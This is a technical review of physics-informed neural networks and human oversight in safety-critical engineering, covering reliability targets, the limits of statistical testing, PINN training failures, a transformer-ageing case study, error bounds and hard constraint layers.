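# Physics-Informed Machine Learning and Human Oversight in Safety-Critical Engineering: Evidence and Failure Modes

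## The problem of reliability in safety-critical engineering

Physics-informed machine learning incorporates physical knowledge, such as a conservation law or an existing simulation, through a model's data, structure, training objective or coupling to a physical model. Human oversight means that people check, correct or overrule an automatic system. Engineers turn to both when they want to use a learned model in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Examples include airliner flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and power grid controls. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, include physical consistency and human oversight among the principles for using AI responsibly in their field, and add that good predictions alone do not make a model fit for deployment. Good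 predictions are not enough because of how such models learn and how rarely a safety-critical system is allowed to fail.

### What average accuracy hides

Most of the models in question are neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and hands the result to the next layer. Nobody writes rules into the network. Engineers supply examples instead, say readings from the sensors on a pump, each paired with the outlet pressure that a gauge recorded, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs come close to the recorded values. The training loss measures how close. For a prediction of pressure it is often the mean squared error over the N examples,

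$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a set of readings, $f(x_i)$ the network's prediction and $y_i$ the recorded pressure.

A machine learning model can have high average accuracy and still fail in the rare cases that a protection system exists to handle. If one reading in a thousand comes from a pump that has begun to draw in vapour, a model can be wrong about every one of those readings and still be right 99.9 percent of the time. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025), a study by a committee of US engineers and computer scientists, describes this as a normal result of statistical learning, which tends to trade errors on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine learning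 researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, and safety engineers at the worst case.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it under stated conditions for a stated time. An example is the probability that a flight-control computer issues correct commands throughout a ten-hour flight, within its specified temperatures and loads. An accuracy score, by contrast, is not tied to any length of time, and its only conditions are those in the test set.

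Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs are noisy, faulty or unlike the training data. A road-sign classifier is robust to weather if it still recognises a stop sign in snow or glare. Robustness to one disturbance does not carry over to another, so a robustness figure means little unless it is clear which disturbance was tested and how. On RobustBench, which tests models on images altered slightly to mislead them, the National Academies found that accuracy had not risen much above 70 percent.

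An out-of-distribution case comes from conditions that the training data did not cover. In an example from the same study, a robot that had learned to pick up objects with one gripper had a drastically lower success rate with a gripper of a different shape.

### The failure rates that engineers must reach

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure condition for airliners as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour or less. This limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many.

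The limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition rests on rough estimates. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. The FAA does not treat the resulting limit as an accident-rate goal, and it does not accept a calculated probability alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, and the FAA rejects even a good calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

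Other industries use safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. They range from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level limits the probability of failure per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example of a system that protects a process plant from overpressure. The system responds when at least two of its three pressure transmitters detect excess pressure. Duplicated electronics process the signals, and either of two valves can shut off the flow. With yearly tests, the calculated probability of failure on demand is 0.00129, so the system reduces the risk by a factor of 777 and falls within SIL 2. The factor drops to 295 when the calculation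 allows for tests that miss some faults and for more failures from shared causes.

Reliability calculations start from the known failure rates of components such as transmitters and valves. Handbooks list no comparable rate for a neural network, because it does not wear out. Like any software, it has its faults from the start, and they cause failures when particular inputs trigger them. Engineers have to derive its failure rate from testing or from an argument about its design.

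### How much testing would show

Suppose that a system fails with constant probability $p$ in each hour, independently of the hours before. The chance that it survives $n$ hours without failure is $(1-p)^n$, or very nearly $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Now let the system run for $n$ hours without failing. Values of $p$ so large that such a run would have had less than a 5 percent chance can be ruled out with 95 percent confidence. The boundary lies where

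$$e^{-pn}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system runs for $n$ hours without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the bound is about one failure in a thousand hours. Lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for ten thousand copies running continuously. A single failure during the test raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

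The table applies the rule to the SILs. The on-demand bands come from The 61508 Association, and the hourly bands come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. Each test amount is how much testing is needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system reaches the weaker end of its band.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
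|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 30 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 300 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million |

Testing is therefore useful for modest reliability targets. Many laboratories could run three hundred realistic demands, and a learned component could be shown to meet such a target that way. At the upper levels, the amount of testing required becomes impractical, above all for functions that run continuously. The drafters of IEC 61508 were aware of this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they highly recommend statistical testing for software at SIL 4 in one part of the standard but concede in another that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high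 reliability.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to measure very low software failure rates. One is to find and fix faults, track the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. In one program they analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing faster than real time helps when inputs are infrequent. A system that receives one input a day could be tested against the same target in 1.32 years if each test lasted a tenth of a second. The method saves no time for flight controls, which handle ten or more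 inputs a second.

Proof can replace some testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that symbolic reasoning has shown to be correct everywhere except in a small region of its inputs. If that region accounts for one millionth of the cases that occur in use, a failure probability of one in a thousand inside it is enough for an overall probability of one in a billion. About 3,000 failure-free samples from the region would show that the program meets the one-in-a-thousand level. According to the National Academies, formal verification does not yet scale to large neural networks, so they lack the proof this method needs.

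According to the book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, failure-free hours of ordinary software count as evidence of reliability only if the version stays exactly the same, the operating conditions and mix of inputs match those of future use, and whoever judges the outputs catches every failure. The first condition is hard to meet in machine learning because engineers usually fix gaps in a model's knowledge by collecting new data and retraining it. The retrained network is a new version, so its count of failure-free hours starts again from zero.

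### Scarce failures and changing conditions

A model needs examples of failures to predict them, but well-run plants produce few. *Physics-informed machine learning for reliability and systems safety applications* (Xu, Kohtz et al., 2023) points out that fault diagnosis needs data from both damaged and undamaged equipment, and that forecasting remaining life needs records of machines that ran until they broke. Maintenance crews usually step in before a machine breaks. The few machines that do break have worked in different environments and on different duties, so each record shows only one of many paths of deterioration. A purely data-driven model loses accuracy outside the range of its data.

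Existing data also tend to come from the wrong place. Companies often collect them as a by-product of ordinary business, Dietterich told Frueh, with no thought for the setting in which the model will work. National Academies trace the resulting mismatch between training and use, called distribution shift, to three causes:

- The system enters conditions that belong to its intended use but that the training data covered poorly.
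- The data came from a simulator, often because the real event is too rare or too dangerous to record, and the simulator differs from reality.
- The mix of cases changes. A fault that was rare in one fleet of pumps may be common in another that runs hotter, and errors that hardly affected the old average now happen every week.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs would help, and some methods do this, but they are limited because a network learns little beyond the features its training task required. One classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as a sign of a bear. If a new kind of object differs from known ones only in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network represents it like a familiar object, and the detector misses it. More varied training data reduce this problem, but no one can check before deployment that they have eliminated it.

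### The gap that the National Academies describe

The best image classifier cited by a National Academies committee correctly labels 97.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. The committee takes an error rate of $10^{-9}$ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems and concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The comparison is loose because many safety functions have far weaker targets, as the table shows, and a wrong label on one video frame seldom causes an accident. The units also differ, since one figure is in errors per image and the other, from aviation, is in failures per hour. But if every wrong output counts as a failure, converting the units widens the gap. Butler and Finelli calculate that a controller with ten inputs a second must keep its error rate per input below about $3\times10^{-15}$ to keep the probability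 of failure below $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission.

The committee links these numbers to a difference in how two professions work. Safety engineers write a specification for each component, list the ways it can fail and restrict its conditions of use until they can vouch for it. Machine learning developers use training examples as the specification and usually want the component to work everywhere. Standards have been slow to address this difference. Many do not cover machine learning at all, and some forbid certain uses of it. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, describes risks and methods. ISO and IEC are developing a fuller specification, but in April 2026 they had only just closed the comment period on a draft of its third part.

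The committee advises designers to assume that the component will err and to build a surrounding system that detects and compensates for its errors, using other sensors, a cautious response to uncertainty or a simpler backup. This leaves open what should detect the errors, and the two main candidates are physical knowledge and people.

### Where physics and people can enter

A conservation law holds in conditions from which nobody has data, which is the main attraction of putting physics into a learned model. Xu and colleagues describe four places for it inside the modelling, and a fifth lies outside the model. Take a network that predicts the temperature in a chemical reactor and helps to control it:

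- A simulator can add to the training data, for example with records of runaway reactions that no operator would provoke on purpose.
- The training objective can include a second term, so that the loss grows when a prediction violates the reactor's energy balance as well as when it misses a measurement.
- Designers can build the balance into the network's structure, so that every output satisfies it whatever values the parameters take.
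- A conventional physical model can make the basic prediction while the network learns only to correct its errors.
- During operation, a separate run-time monitor can compare the network's commands with a temperature limit and block or replace those that would exceed it.

The run-time monitor limits the harm from the model's errors without correcting them. The other four are meant to improve the model itself, and testing whether they do requires an ablation. In an ablation, researchers train the same network on the same data with and without one component, here the physics-based energy-balance term, and compare both versions on the same test. Without that control, a physics-informed model's better score may come from a larger network or more careful tuning. If the test data resemble the training data, the ablation again measures average accuracy and doesn't test how the model handles the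 runaway reaction.

People are also involved before training, when they label the examples. They draw a box around each pedestrian in a picture or decide which vibration record shows a cracked bearing, and the model learns their mistakes as well as their knowledge. Once the system is in use, it can pass cases it is uncertain about to a person, which is called deferral. Deferral is only as reliable as the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Alternatively, a person can decide every case, using the model's output as advice. That person is in the loop, because nothing happens until they decide, and is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

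The remaining role is supervision, in which a person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when it goes wrong. Pilots have done this for decades. The FAA allows a manufacturer to count on the crew's response to a failure if responding takes no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. The assessment must also consider what information the crew receives, how complex the required action is and how long the pilots take to respond.

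## Physical laws as a penalty during training

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained with a penalty for violating a governing equation. The equation is usually a partial differential equation, which relates the rates at which a quantity changes in space and in time. Equations of this kind describe heat spreading through oil and pressure waves in a pipe.

The idea dates from the mid-1990s, when Dissanayake and Phan-Thien trained small networks this way. According to *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Basir and Senocak, 2022), few people used it at first, probably because computers were too slow. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis gave the method its current name, and it spread widely after they published their version in 2019.

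### How a PINN is trained

The network's inputs are a position $x$ and a time $t$. Its output $\hat u(x,t)$ is an estimate of some quantity, say the temperature, at that place and moment. Training repeats four steps:

1. The software picks collocation points, which are positions and times at which it will check the equation. Nobody needs to have measured anything there.
2. At each point it computes the output and its derivatives. A network is a chain of simple operations, so the software can apply the chain rule through all of them. This is automatic differentiation, and it gives the exact derivatives of the network's output, apart from rounding.
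3. It puts these derivatives into the governing equation. The amount by which the two sides fail to match is the residual $r$.
4. It computes the loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

Latrach, Malki and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems*, write the loss as a weighted sum of three mean squared errors:

$$L=\frac{\lambda_d}{N_d}\sum_{i}\left(\hat u(x_i,t_i)-u_i\right)^2+\frac{\lambda_r}{N_r}\sum_{j} r(x_j,t_j)^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{N_b}\sum_{k}\left(\hat u(x_k,t_k)-g_k\right)^2$$

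The first term compares the output with measurements $u_i$. The second adds up the squared residuals at the collocation points. The third compares the output with the boundary and initial conditions, which are the known values $g_k$ at the edges of the region and at the starting time. A differential equation has many solutions, and these conditions single out one of them. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

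This loss treats the equation as a soft constraint, so training penalises violations but does not rule them out. A hard constraint makes violations impossible by construction.

PINNs are most attractive when measurements are few. An ordinary network trained on readings from two thermometers has no information about the temperature between them, but a PINN can check its predictions against the heat equation at a hundred thousand points in between. Without the measurement term, a PINN can solve the equation from its boundary and initial conditions alone. It can also estimate an unknown property, such as a material's conductivity, by treating it as another parameter and adjusting it until the equation and measurements agree. However, Latrach and colleagues rate PINNs as less accurate than conventional numerical simulators and see no current intention to replace those simulators in critical applications.

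### The convection equation

The standard test of a PINN is an equation that a student can solve by hand:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0$$

The convection equation, $u_t + \beta u_x = 0$, describes a pattern that a steady current carries along at speed $\beta$ without changing its shape. If the pattern at time zero is $h(x)$, the solution is $u(x,t) = h(x-\beta t)$. By the chain rule, $u_t = -\beta h'$ and $u_x = h'$, so the terms $u_t$ and $\beta u_x$ cancel.

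In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tested a PINN with four layers of 50 units on a sine wave moving at speed $\beta$ around a ring of length $2\pi$, where the exact solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$. They tried a wide range of learning rates, trained from at least ten random starting points and averaged the errors. The PINN worked at low speeds and failed at higher ones. They report a relative error of almost 100 percent for $\beta$ above 10, but their detailed results are somewhat lower, at 75 percent for $\beta=20$ and 96 percent for $\beta=40$. In a second problem, which combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93 percent when both coefficients were 5.

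They then tried two remedies. The first, curriculum training, trains the network with a small $\beta$, then uses the resulting parameters as the starting point for a slightly larger $\beta$. The second divides the time span into short segments and solves them in order, using the solution at the end of each segment as the initial condition for the next.

| Problem | Error of the ordinary PINN | Error with the remedy | Remedy |
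|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, $\beta=20$ | 75% | 1.0% | Curriculum |
| Convection, $\beta=30$ | 90% | 2.0% | Curriculum |
| Convection, $\beta=40$ | 96% | 5.3% | Curriculum |
| Convection, $\beta=30$, separate runs | 74% | 10.5% | Time segments |
| Convection, $\beta=40$, separate runs | 83% | 24% | Time segments |
| Reaction–diffusion, both coefficients 5 | 93% | 2.4% | Time segments |

Curriculum training did not change the network's architecture, so the network could already represent the solution to within a few percent, but ordinary training did not find the right parameters. Basir (2022), in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, reached the same conclusion more directly. On a problem with a very sharp change near one boundary, a network trained on values of the exact solution fitted it accurately, but the same network failed when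 trained on the equation instead.

A constant function shows how a small residual can accompany a large error. If $\hat u$ has the same value everywhere, both of its derivatives are zero, so it satisfies the convection equation exactly for any $\beta$. It also satisfies the periodic boundary condition, so only the initial-condition term penalises it. If the constant is zero, the relative error is exactly 100 percent, because the error is as large as the solution itself. A PINN with a 96 percent error is therefore barely more accurate than a network that always outputs zero.

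The initial condition does not rule out such answers either. One example is the true wave multiplied by a factor $g(t)$ that equals 1 at the start and falls smoothly to 0 before the next time the software checks the equation. Its residual, $g'(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$, is zero at every collocation point. The function therefore fits the initial condition and has zero training loss, but it is wrong almost everywhere.

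### Why training goes wrong

Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss that is hard to minimise, with ill-conditioning as one of several causes. A loss is ill-conditioned when it rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Steps short enough for the steep directions make almost no progress along the flat ones. Derivatives cause this because they magnify fine ripples much more than smooth changes. On a grid with $N$ points, they estimate that the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, grows as $(\beta N)^2$ for convection. With $\beta=30$ and $N=100$, that is about nine million, leaving out constant factors. Lowering the weight on the equation made the loss easier to minimise, but the network then satisfied the equation less well.

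The terms of the loss may also differ greatly in size. Basir and Senocak used the equation $u''=f$ with the solution $\sin(\omega\pi x)$. If the network's amplitude is slightly wrong, differentiating twice multiplies the error by $(\omega\pi)^2$, and squaring the residual makes the factor $(\omega\pi)^4$. For $\omega=15$ this is about five million, while an error at the boundary is only squared. The optimiser can therefore reduce the total loss for a long time without getting the boundary right.

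In the test, the PINN's relative error was about 0.1 percent at $\omega=5$, 32 percent at $\omega=10$ and 1,650 percent at $\omega=15$. The figure's caption attributes these errors to the comparison network, but the text describes the opposite result, so the labels are probably swapped. A method that treats the boundary values as formal constraints and adjusts their weights during training kept the error below 1 percent in all three cases.

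Choosing the weights by hand is hard. Developers of an ordinary network would try several settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Basir points out that someone solving an equation has no such data, because they don't yet know the solution.

A third difficulty is that neural networks tend to learn slow variations before rapid ones, and a fast wave or a sharp front contains many rapid variations. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same test Basir and Senocak's comparison network, trained on the exact values, fit $\omega=15$ with an error of about 3 percent.

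Training may also fail to carry information inward from the boundary. In the convection equation, the solution at later times depends on the wave at time zero. But the residual only measures whether neighbouring values are consistent with each other, and the optimiser fits all times at once, so it can settle on a constant for later times before the correct wave has reached them. Solving in time segments prevents this, as does causal weighting, which keeps a collocation point's weight close to zero until the residuals at earlier times are small.

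Finally, the network may satisfy the equation only at the points where the software checks it. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the residual of failed PINNs along a line through the collocation points. The residual dipped at each point and was large in between, much as in the example with $g(t)$. They also computed the loss at a large set of fresh points, where it stayed high while the training loss fell. When they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, so that it could no longer dip at isolated points, the same network solved the problem. This failure is easy to detect because checking the loss at fresh collocation points takes almost no computation.

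### The dispute over numerical precision

The 2021 paper describes an optimiser stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small step increases the loss. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the optimiser stops because of rounding. Most machine learning software stores numbers in single precision (FP32), which has about seven significant digits, compared with about 16 in double precision (FP64). The usual optimiser for PINNs, L-BFGS, stops when its steps make too little difference, with a default threshold of $10^{-7}$. Single precision cannot distinguish 1 from any number closer to it than about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. The optimiser may therefore detect no change and stop when it could still make progress.

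Switching from single to double precision reduced an ordinary PINN's mean relative error on convection at $\beta=50$ from 69 percent to 0.6 percent. On three other standard problems, the error fell to below 3 percent. The most telling experiment continued training a network in double precision after it had failed in single precision. Its error dropped steeply without the loss having to rise first, as it would have if the network had been stuck in a separate local minimum.

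He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested the claim with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 5 percent. At $\beta=50$, switching from single to double precision raised the ordinary PINN's successes only from none in five to one in five. The errors improved more than this count shows, from between 80 and 101 percent in single precision to 4.5, 5.2, 7.7, 8.0 and 74 percent in double precision. With a limit of 10 percent, four of the five double-precision runs would have succeeded. Precision therefore helps a great deal, but one run still failed badly, although it differed from the others only in its random starting point, and for safety-critical use that failure matters more than the average.

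Andersen and Matsubara found a different limit, the number of collocation points. On a wave equation, double precision worked with 10,201 points but failed with 144. Their penalty on the residual's slope made the 144-point case work, and on convection it worked even in single precision. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, training and test losses both stayed high, and double precision solved the problem.

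Results with other methods are also evidence against limited precision as the root cause. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) introduces an optimiser designed for ill-conditioned losses. In single precision, it solved Burgers' equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, to a relative error of about $5\times10^{-7}$ in 9.8 seconds. Higher precision still helps with a conventional optimiser. In *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026), double precision cut the error on a Poisson problem about tenfold but made the computation much longer.

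These results suggest that ill-conditioning slows training and that rounding determines how soon it stalls. Having too few collocation points is a separate problem, which higher numerical precision does not fix. The 2021 diagnosis was right that the loss is difficult to optimize, but probably wrong that the optimizer gets trapped.

*A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks* (Koyamada, 2026) reports that a network can match a function closely and still have the wrong derivatives. Koyamada trained networks on values of $e^x$ between −2 and 2. With 128 training points, the typical error in the values was 0.005, but the error in the second derivative reached 6.9, on an interval where the true second derivative is at most 7.4. More training points did not reliably help. In a separate comparison, using sine as the activation function reduced the largest error in the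 second derivative to 3.9.

These networks were trained without an equation, whereas a PINN's loss penalises this kind of error at its collocation points. The result applies most directly when the loss gives the equation little weight relative to the measurements. In such cases, a good fit to the sensor data does not guarantee that heat flows or stresses computed from the derivatives are right.

### When the equation is wrong

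In the failures described so far, the PINN doesn't solve the equation it is given, but a PINN can also solve the wrong equation perfectly. Suppose the true speed in the convection problem is 30 and the engineer enters 29. A perfectly trained PINN returns $\sin(x-29t)$, with zero residual everywhere. Its relative error at time $t$ is $2\sin(t/2)$, so an error of about 3 percent in the speed produces a 96 percent error in the solution at $t=1$, as large as the error from a complete failure of training.

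Measurements can reveal the mistake, and they can correct it if the software treats the speed as unknown. This correction works only when a coefficient is wrong. If the equation lacks a term, such as one for heat carried by moving oil, adjusting the remaining coefficients may produce a good fit under the measured conditions and a poor one elsewhere. Training then produces a compromise between fitting the data and satisfying the equation, and the weights in the loss determine how closely the result matches each.

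### Estimating the temperature and ageing of a transformer

Ramirez, Pino and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-based Attention Physics-informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Ageing Assessment of Transformers*, applied a PINN to a working machine, a 1,100 kVA transformer at a floating solar plant in Cáceres, Spain. The windings of such a transformer sit in oil, with paper as insulation. Heat weakens the paper, and its loss of strength is the main way these transformers fail. Under the standard formula from the IEC, the rate of ageing at winding temperature $\Theta$, in degrees Celsius, is

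$$V=2^{(\Theta-98)/6}$$

so it doubles with every 6 °C. At 98 °C the paper ages one minute per minute, with an expected life of 30 years. Operators would like to know the temperature of the hottest spot, but sensors inside the windings are expensive, and the hottest spot moves.

The PINN estimates the oil temperature $\Theta_O$ at each height $x$ in the tank from a heat-diffusion equation:

$$\frac{\partial^2\Theta_O}{\partial x^2}+\frac{1}{k}\left[P_0+P_K(t)-h(\Theta_O-\Theta_A)\right]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\frac{\partial\Theta_O}{\partial t}$$

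Here $P_0$ and $P_K$ are the no-load and load heat losses, $\Theta_A$ is the temperature of the surrounding air, and $k$, $h$ and $\alpha$ describe how the oil conducts, gives off and stores heat. The boundary conditions set the bottom oil to air temperature and the top oil to its measured temperature. A second IEC formula then converts oil temperature into winding temperature.

The data covered four days at one reading per minute. Ramirez and colleagues compared three versions of the PINN with a conventional finite-element solution of the same equation. The largest error was 5.3 °C for the ordinary version and about 2.8 °C for the best one, which gives more weight to points where the residual has stayed large. Because the rate of ageing rises exponentially with temperature, an error of 2.8 °C changes the estimated rate by up to 38 percent at that place and moment.

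Based on readings from three fibre-optic sensors in the windings, the insulation had aged by 7.65 minutes over the four days. The PINN's estimate differed from this figure by 4.2 percent, and the estimate from the usual IEC method, which ignores height, differed by 10 percent. The IEC method also slightly underestimated the temperature of the hottest spot while the plant was generating, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

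The comparison with sensors makes this study stronger than most tests on invented data, but several things limit what follows from it:

- The transformer was cool. Ageing of 7.65 minutes in four days is what the formula gives for a constant winding temperature of about 41 °C. The test contains no evidence about temperatures near 98 °C, where errors would matter.
- Ramirez and colleagues did not run the finite-element solution through the same ageing formula and compare that with the sensors. The gain over the IEC method may come entirely from using an equation that includes height, with or without a network.
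- A network trained without the equation gave physically meaningless temperatures inside the tank. This shows that the physics was necessary with measurements only at the top and bottom. The reference, however, was a solution of the same equation, so the test could not show whether the equation was right.
- They chose the network's size and its number of training points by comparing 390 trained models with the finite-element solution. This gets round the lack of validation data that Basir describes, but only by solving the problem with a conventional method first.

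The best PINN was also slower overall. It needed 859 seconds of training before it could produce an answer in 1.5 seconds, while the finite-element solver needed 26 seconds. Because the PINN's only inputs are position and time, it would ordinarily need retraining for each new load record. Ramirez and colleagues expect PINNs to compare better on problems with more dimensions, where conventional solvers slow down.

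They acknowledge that the equation has only one spatial dimension, assumes uniform heating and leaves out the circulation of the oil. They also warn that it may no longer describe the transformer accurately as the insulation's thermal properties change towards the end of the transformer's life, when an operator most needs a correct estimate.

A later version attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Reliable Transformer Prognostics*, replaced each fixed parameter with a probability distribution. They drew many sets of parameters from these distributions and used the spread of the resulting outputs to measure uncertainty. The worst error in estimated ageing was 4.1 percent, against 14.6 percent for an ordinary PINN. These errors are differences from the finite-element model, not from sensor readings,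 so they would not reveal a mistake in the equation that the PINNs and the finite-element model share.

The uncertainty estimates were much too narrow. In the configuration that Ramirez and colleagues selected, only 32 percent of the true values lay within the predicted intervals, which extend one standard deviation on either side and should contain about 68 percent. Ramirez and colleagues nonetheless cite 35 percent coverage in a similar configuration as confirmation that the intervals are well calibrated. When they added noise to the inputs, coverage fell to about 22 percent. A simpler method, which switches off random units of the network and measures how much the output varies, had larger errors but covered 71 percent. An operator who relied on the intervals to decide when to inspect the transformer would be overconfident most of the time.

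### What an error bound can certify

For some equations, mathematics can turn a PINN's residual into a guaranteed limit on its error. Convection is the simplest case. Let $e=\hat u-u$ be the difference between the network's output and the exact solution. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial e}{\partial x}=r$$

An observer who moves with the current sees the error change at the rate $r$. If the residual never exceeds $R$ in size, and the error at the start never exceeds $E_0$, then

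$$|e(x,t)|\le E_0+tR$$

provided that the network's output matches exactly at the two ends of the ring. With $E_0=0.001$ and $R=0.01$, the error at $t=1$ is at most 0.011. This holds for every position, however the training went, and needs no knowledge of the exact solution.

$R$ is hard to determine because it must be the largest residual anywhere in the region, not only at the collocation points. In the example with $g(t)$, the residual is zero at every collocation point, but the error is close to 100 percent. A valid bound therefore needs a proof that covers the space between the points. One method is to calculate how fast the residual can change and add the most it could rise between neighbouring points to the largest sampled value. Another is interval arithmetic, which computes with whole ranges of inputs at once. For large networks, both methods require a lot of computation or give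 very loose bounds.

The equation itself can also make the bound useless. For the reaction equation $u_t=\rho u(1-u)$, small errors may grow exponentially. As long as the estimate and the solution both stay between 0 and 1, the corresponding limit is

$$|e(t)|\le e^{\rho t}E_0+\frac{e^{\rho t}-1}{\rho}R$$

With $\rho=5$, $t=1$ and the same two numbers as before, the error bound is 0.44 for a quantity that ranges only from 0 to 1. The actual error may be far smaller, but this bound cannot be used to prove that.

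Even a tight bound only limits the network's error relative to the exact solution of the equation the engineer wrote down. The PINN with a speed of 29 instead of 30 has a bound of zero but an error of 96 percent. A drifting boundary sensor has a similar effect, because the network then solves the right equation with the wrong boundary conditions. A bound can therefore replace testing of the numerical solution, but the equation and its inputs still need checking against the real machine.

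Conformal prediction, which Ramirez and colleagues list as an alternative to their Bayesian method, sets the width of its intervals from the model's errors on measurements held back from training. It guarantees that the intervals will contain the true value in, say, 95 percent of cases on average, but only if new cases come from the same conditions as the held-back data. Intervals based on four mild days would carry no guarantee for the transformer's first heatwave at full load.

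## Physical laws built into the model's structure

Unlike a PINN's penalty, a hard constraint rules out violations of a physical law altogether. This matters most where one model feeds another. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) points out that engineers chain models of separate process units in chemical plants, so an imbalance in one becomes an input to the next.

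### Projecting a prediction onto an equation

Suppose that a network predicts a list of quantities $\hat y$, and that physics requires them to satisfy a set of linear equations $Ay=b$. At a pipe junction with two outlets, $y$ holds the two outlet flows, $A$ is the row $(1\;\;1)$ and $b$ is the inlet flow. A projection layer, placed after the network's last layer, replaces $\hat y$ with the nearest point that satisfies the equations:

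$$\tilde y=\arg\min_y \tfrac12\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ay=b$$

Introducing a multiplier for each equation and setting the derivatives to zero gives $y=\hat y-A^\top\lambda$. Substituting this into $Ay=b$ determines $\lambda$, and the result is

$$\tilde y=\hat y-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat y-b)$$

The last bracket is the violation, and the matrices in front of it spread the correction over the outputs. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for equations that also include the network's inputs. The layer has no trainable parameters and requires a few matrix multiplications. It is also active during training, so the network learns with the correction in place.

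The layer guarantees that $A\tilde y=b$, up to rounding, for every input, including out-of-distribution ones. The equations must be independent of each other, because otherwise $AA^\top$ has no inverse. If the true values $y$ also satisfy the equations, Pythagoras' theorem gives a second guarantee:

$$\lVert\tilde y-y\rVert^2=\lVert\hat y-y\rVert^2-\lVert\hat y-\tilde y\rVert^2$$

The projection therefore cannot increase the total squared error, although it can increase the error of a single output.

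Alternatively, the network can predict only some of the quantities, with the rest calculated from the equations. At the junction, it would predict one outlet flow, and subtracting that from the inlet flow would give the other. The balance again holds exactly, but any error in the first outlet flow reappears in the second with the opposite sign.

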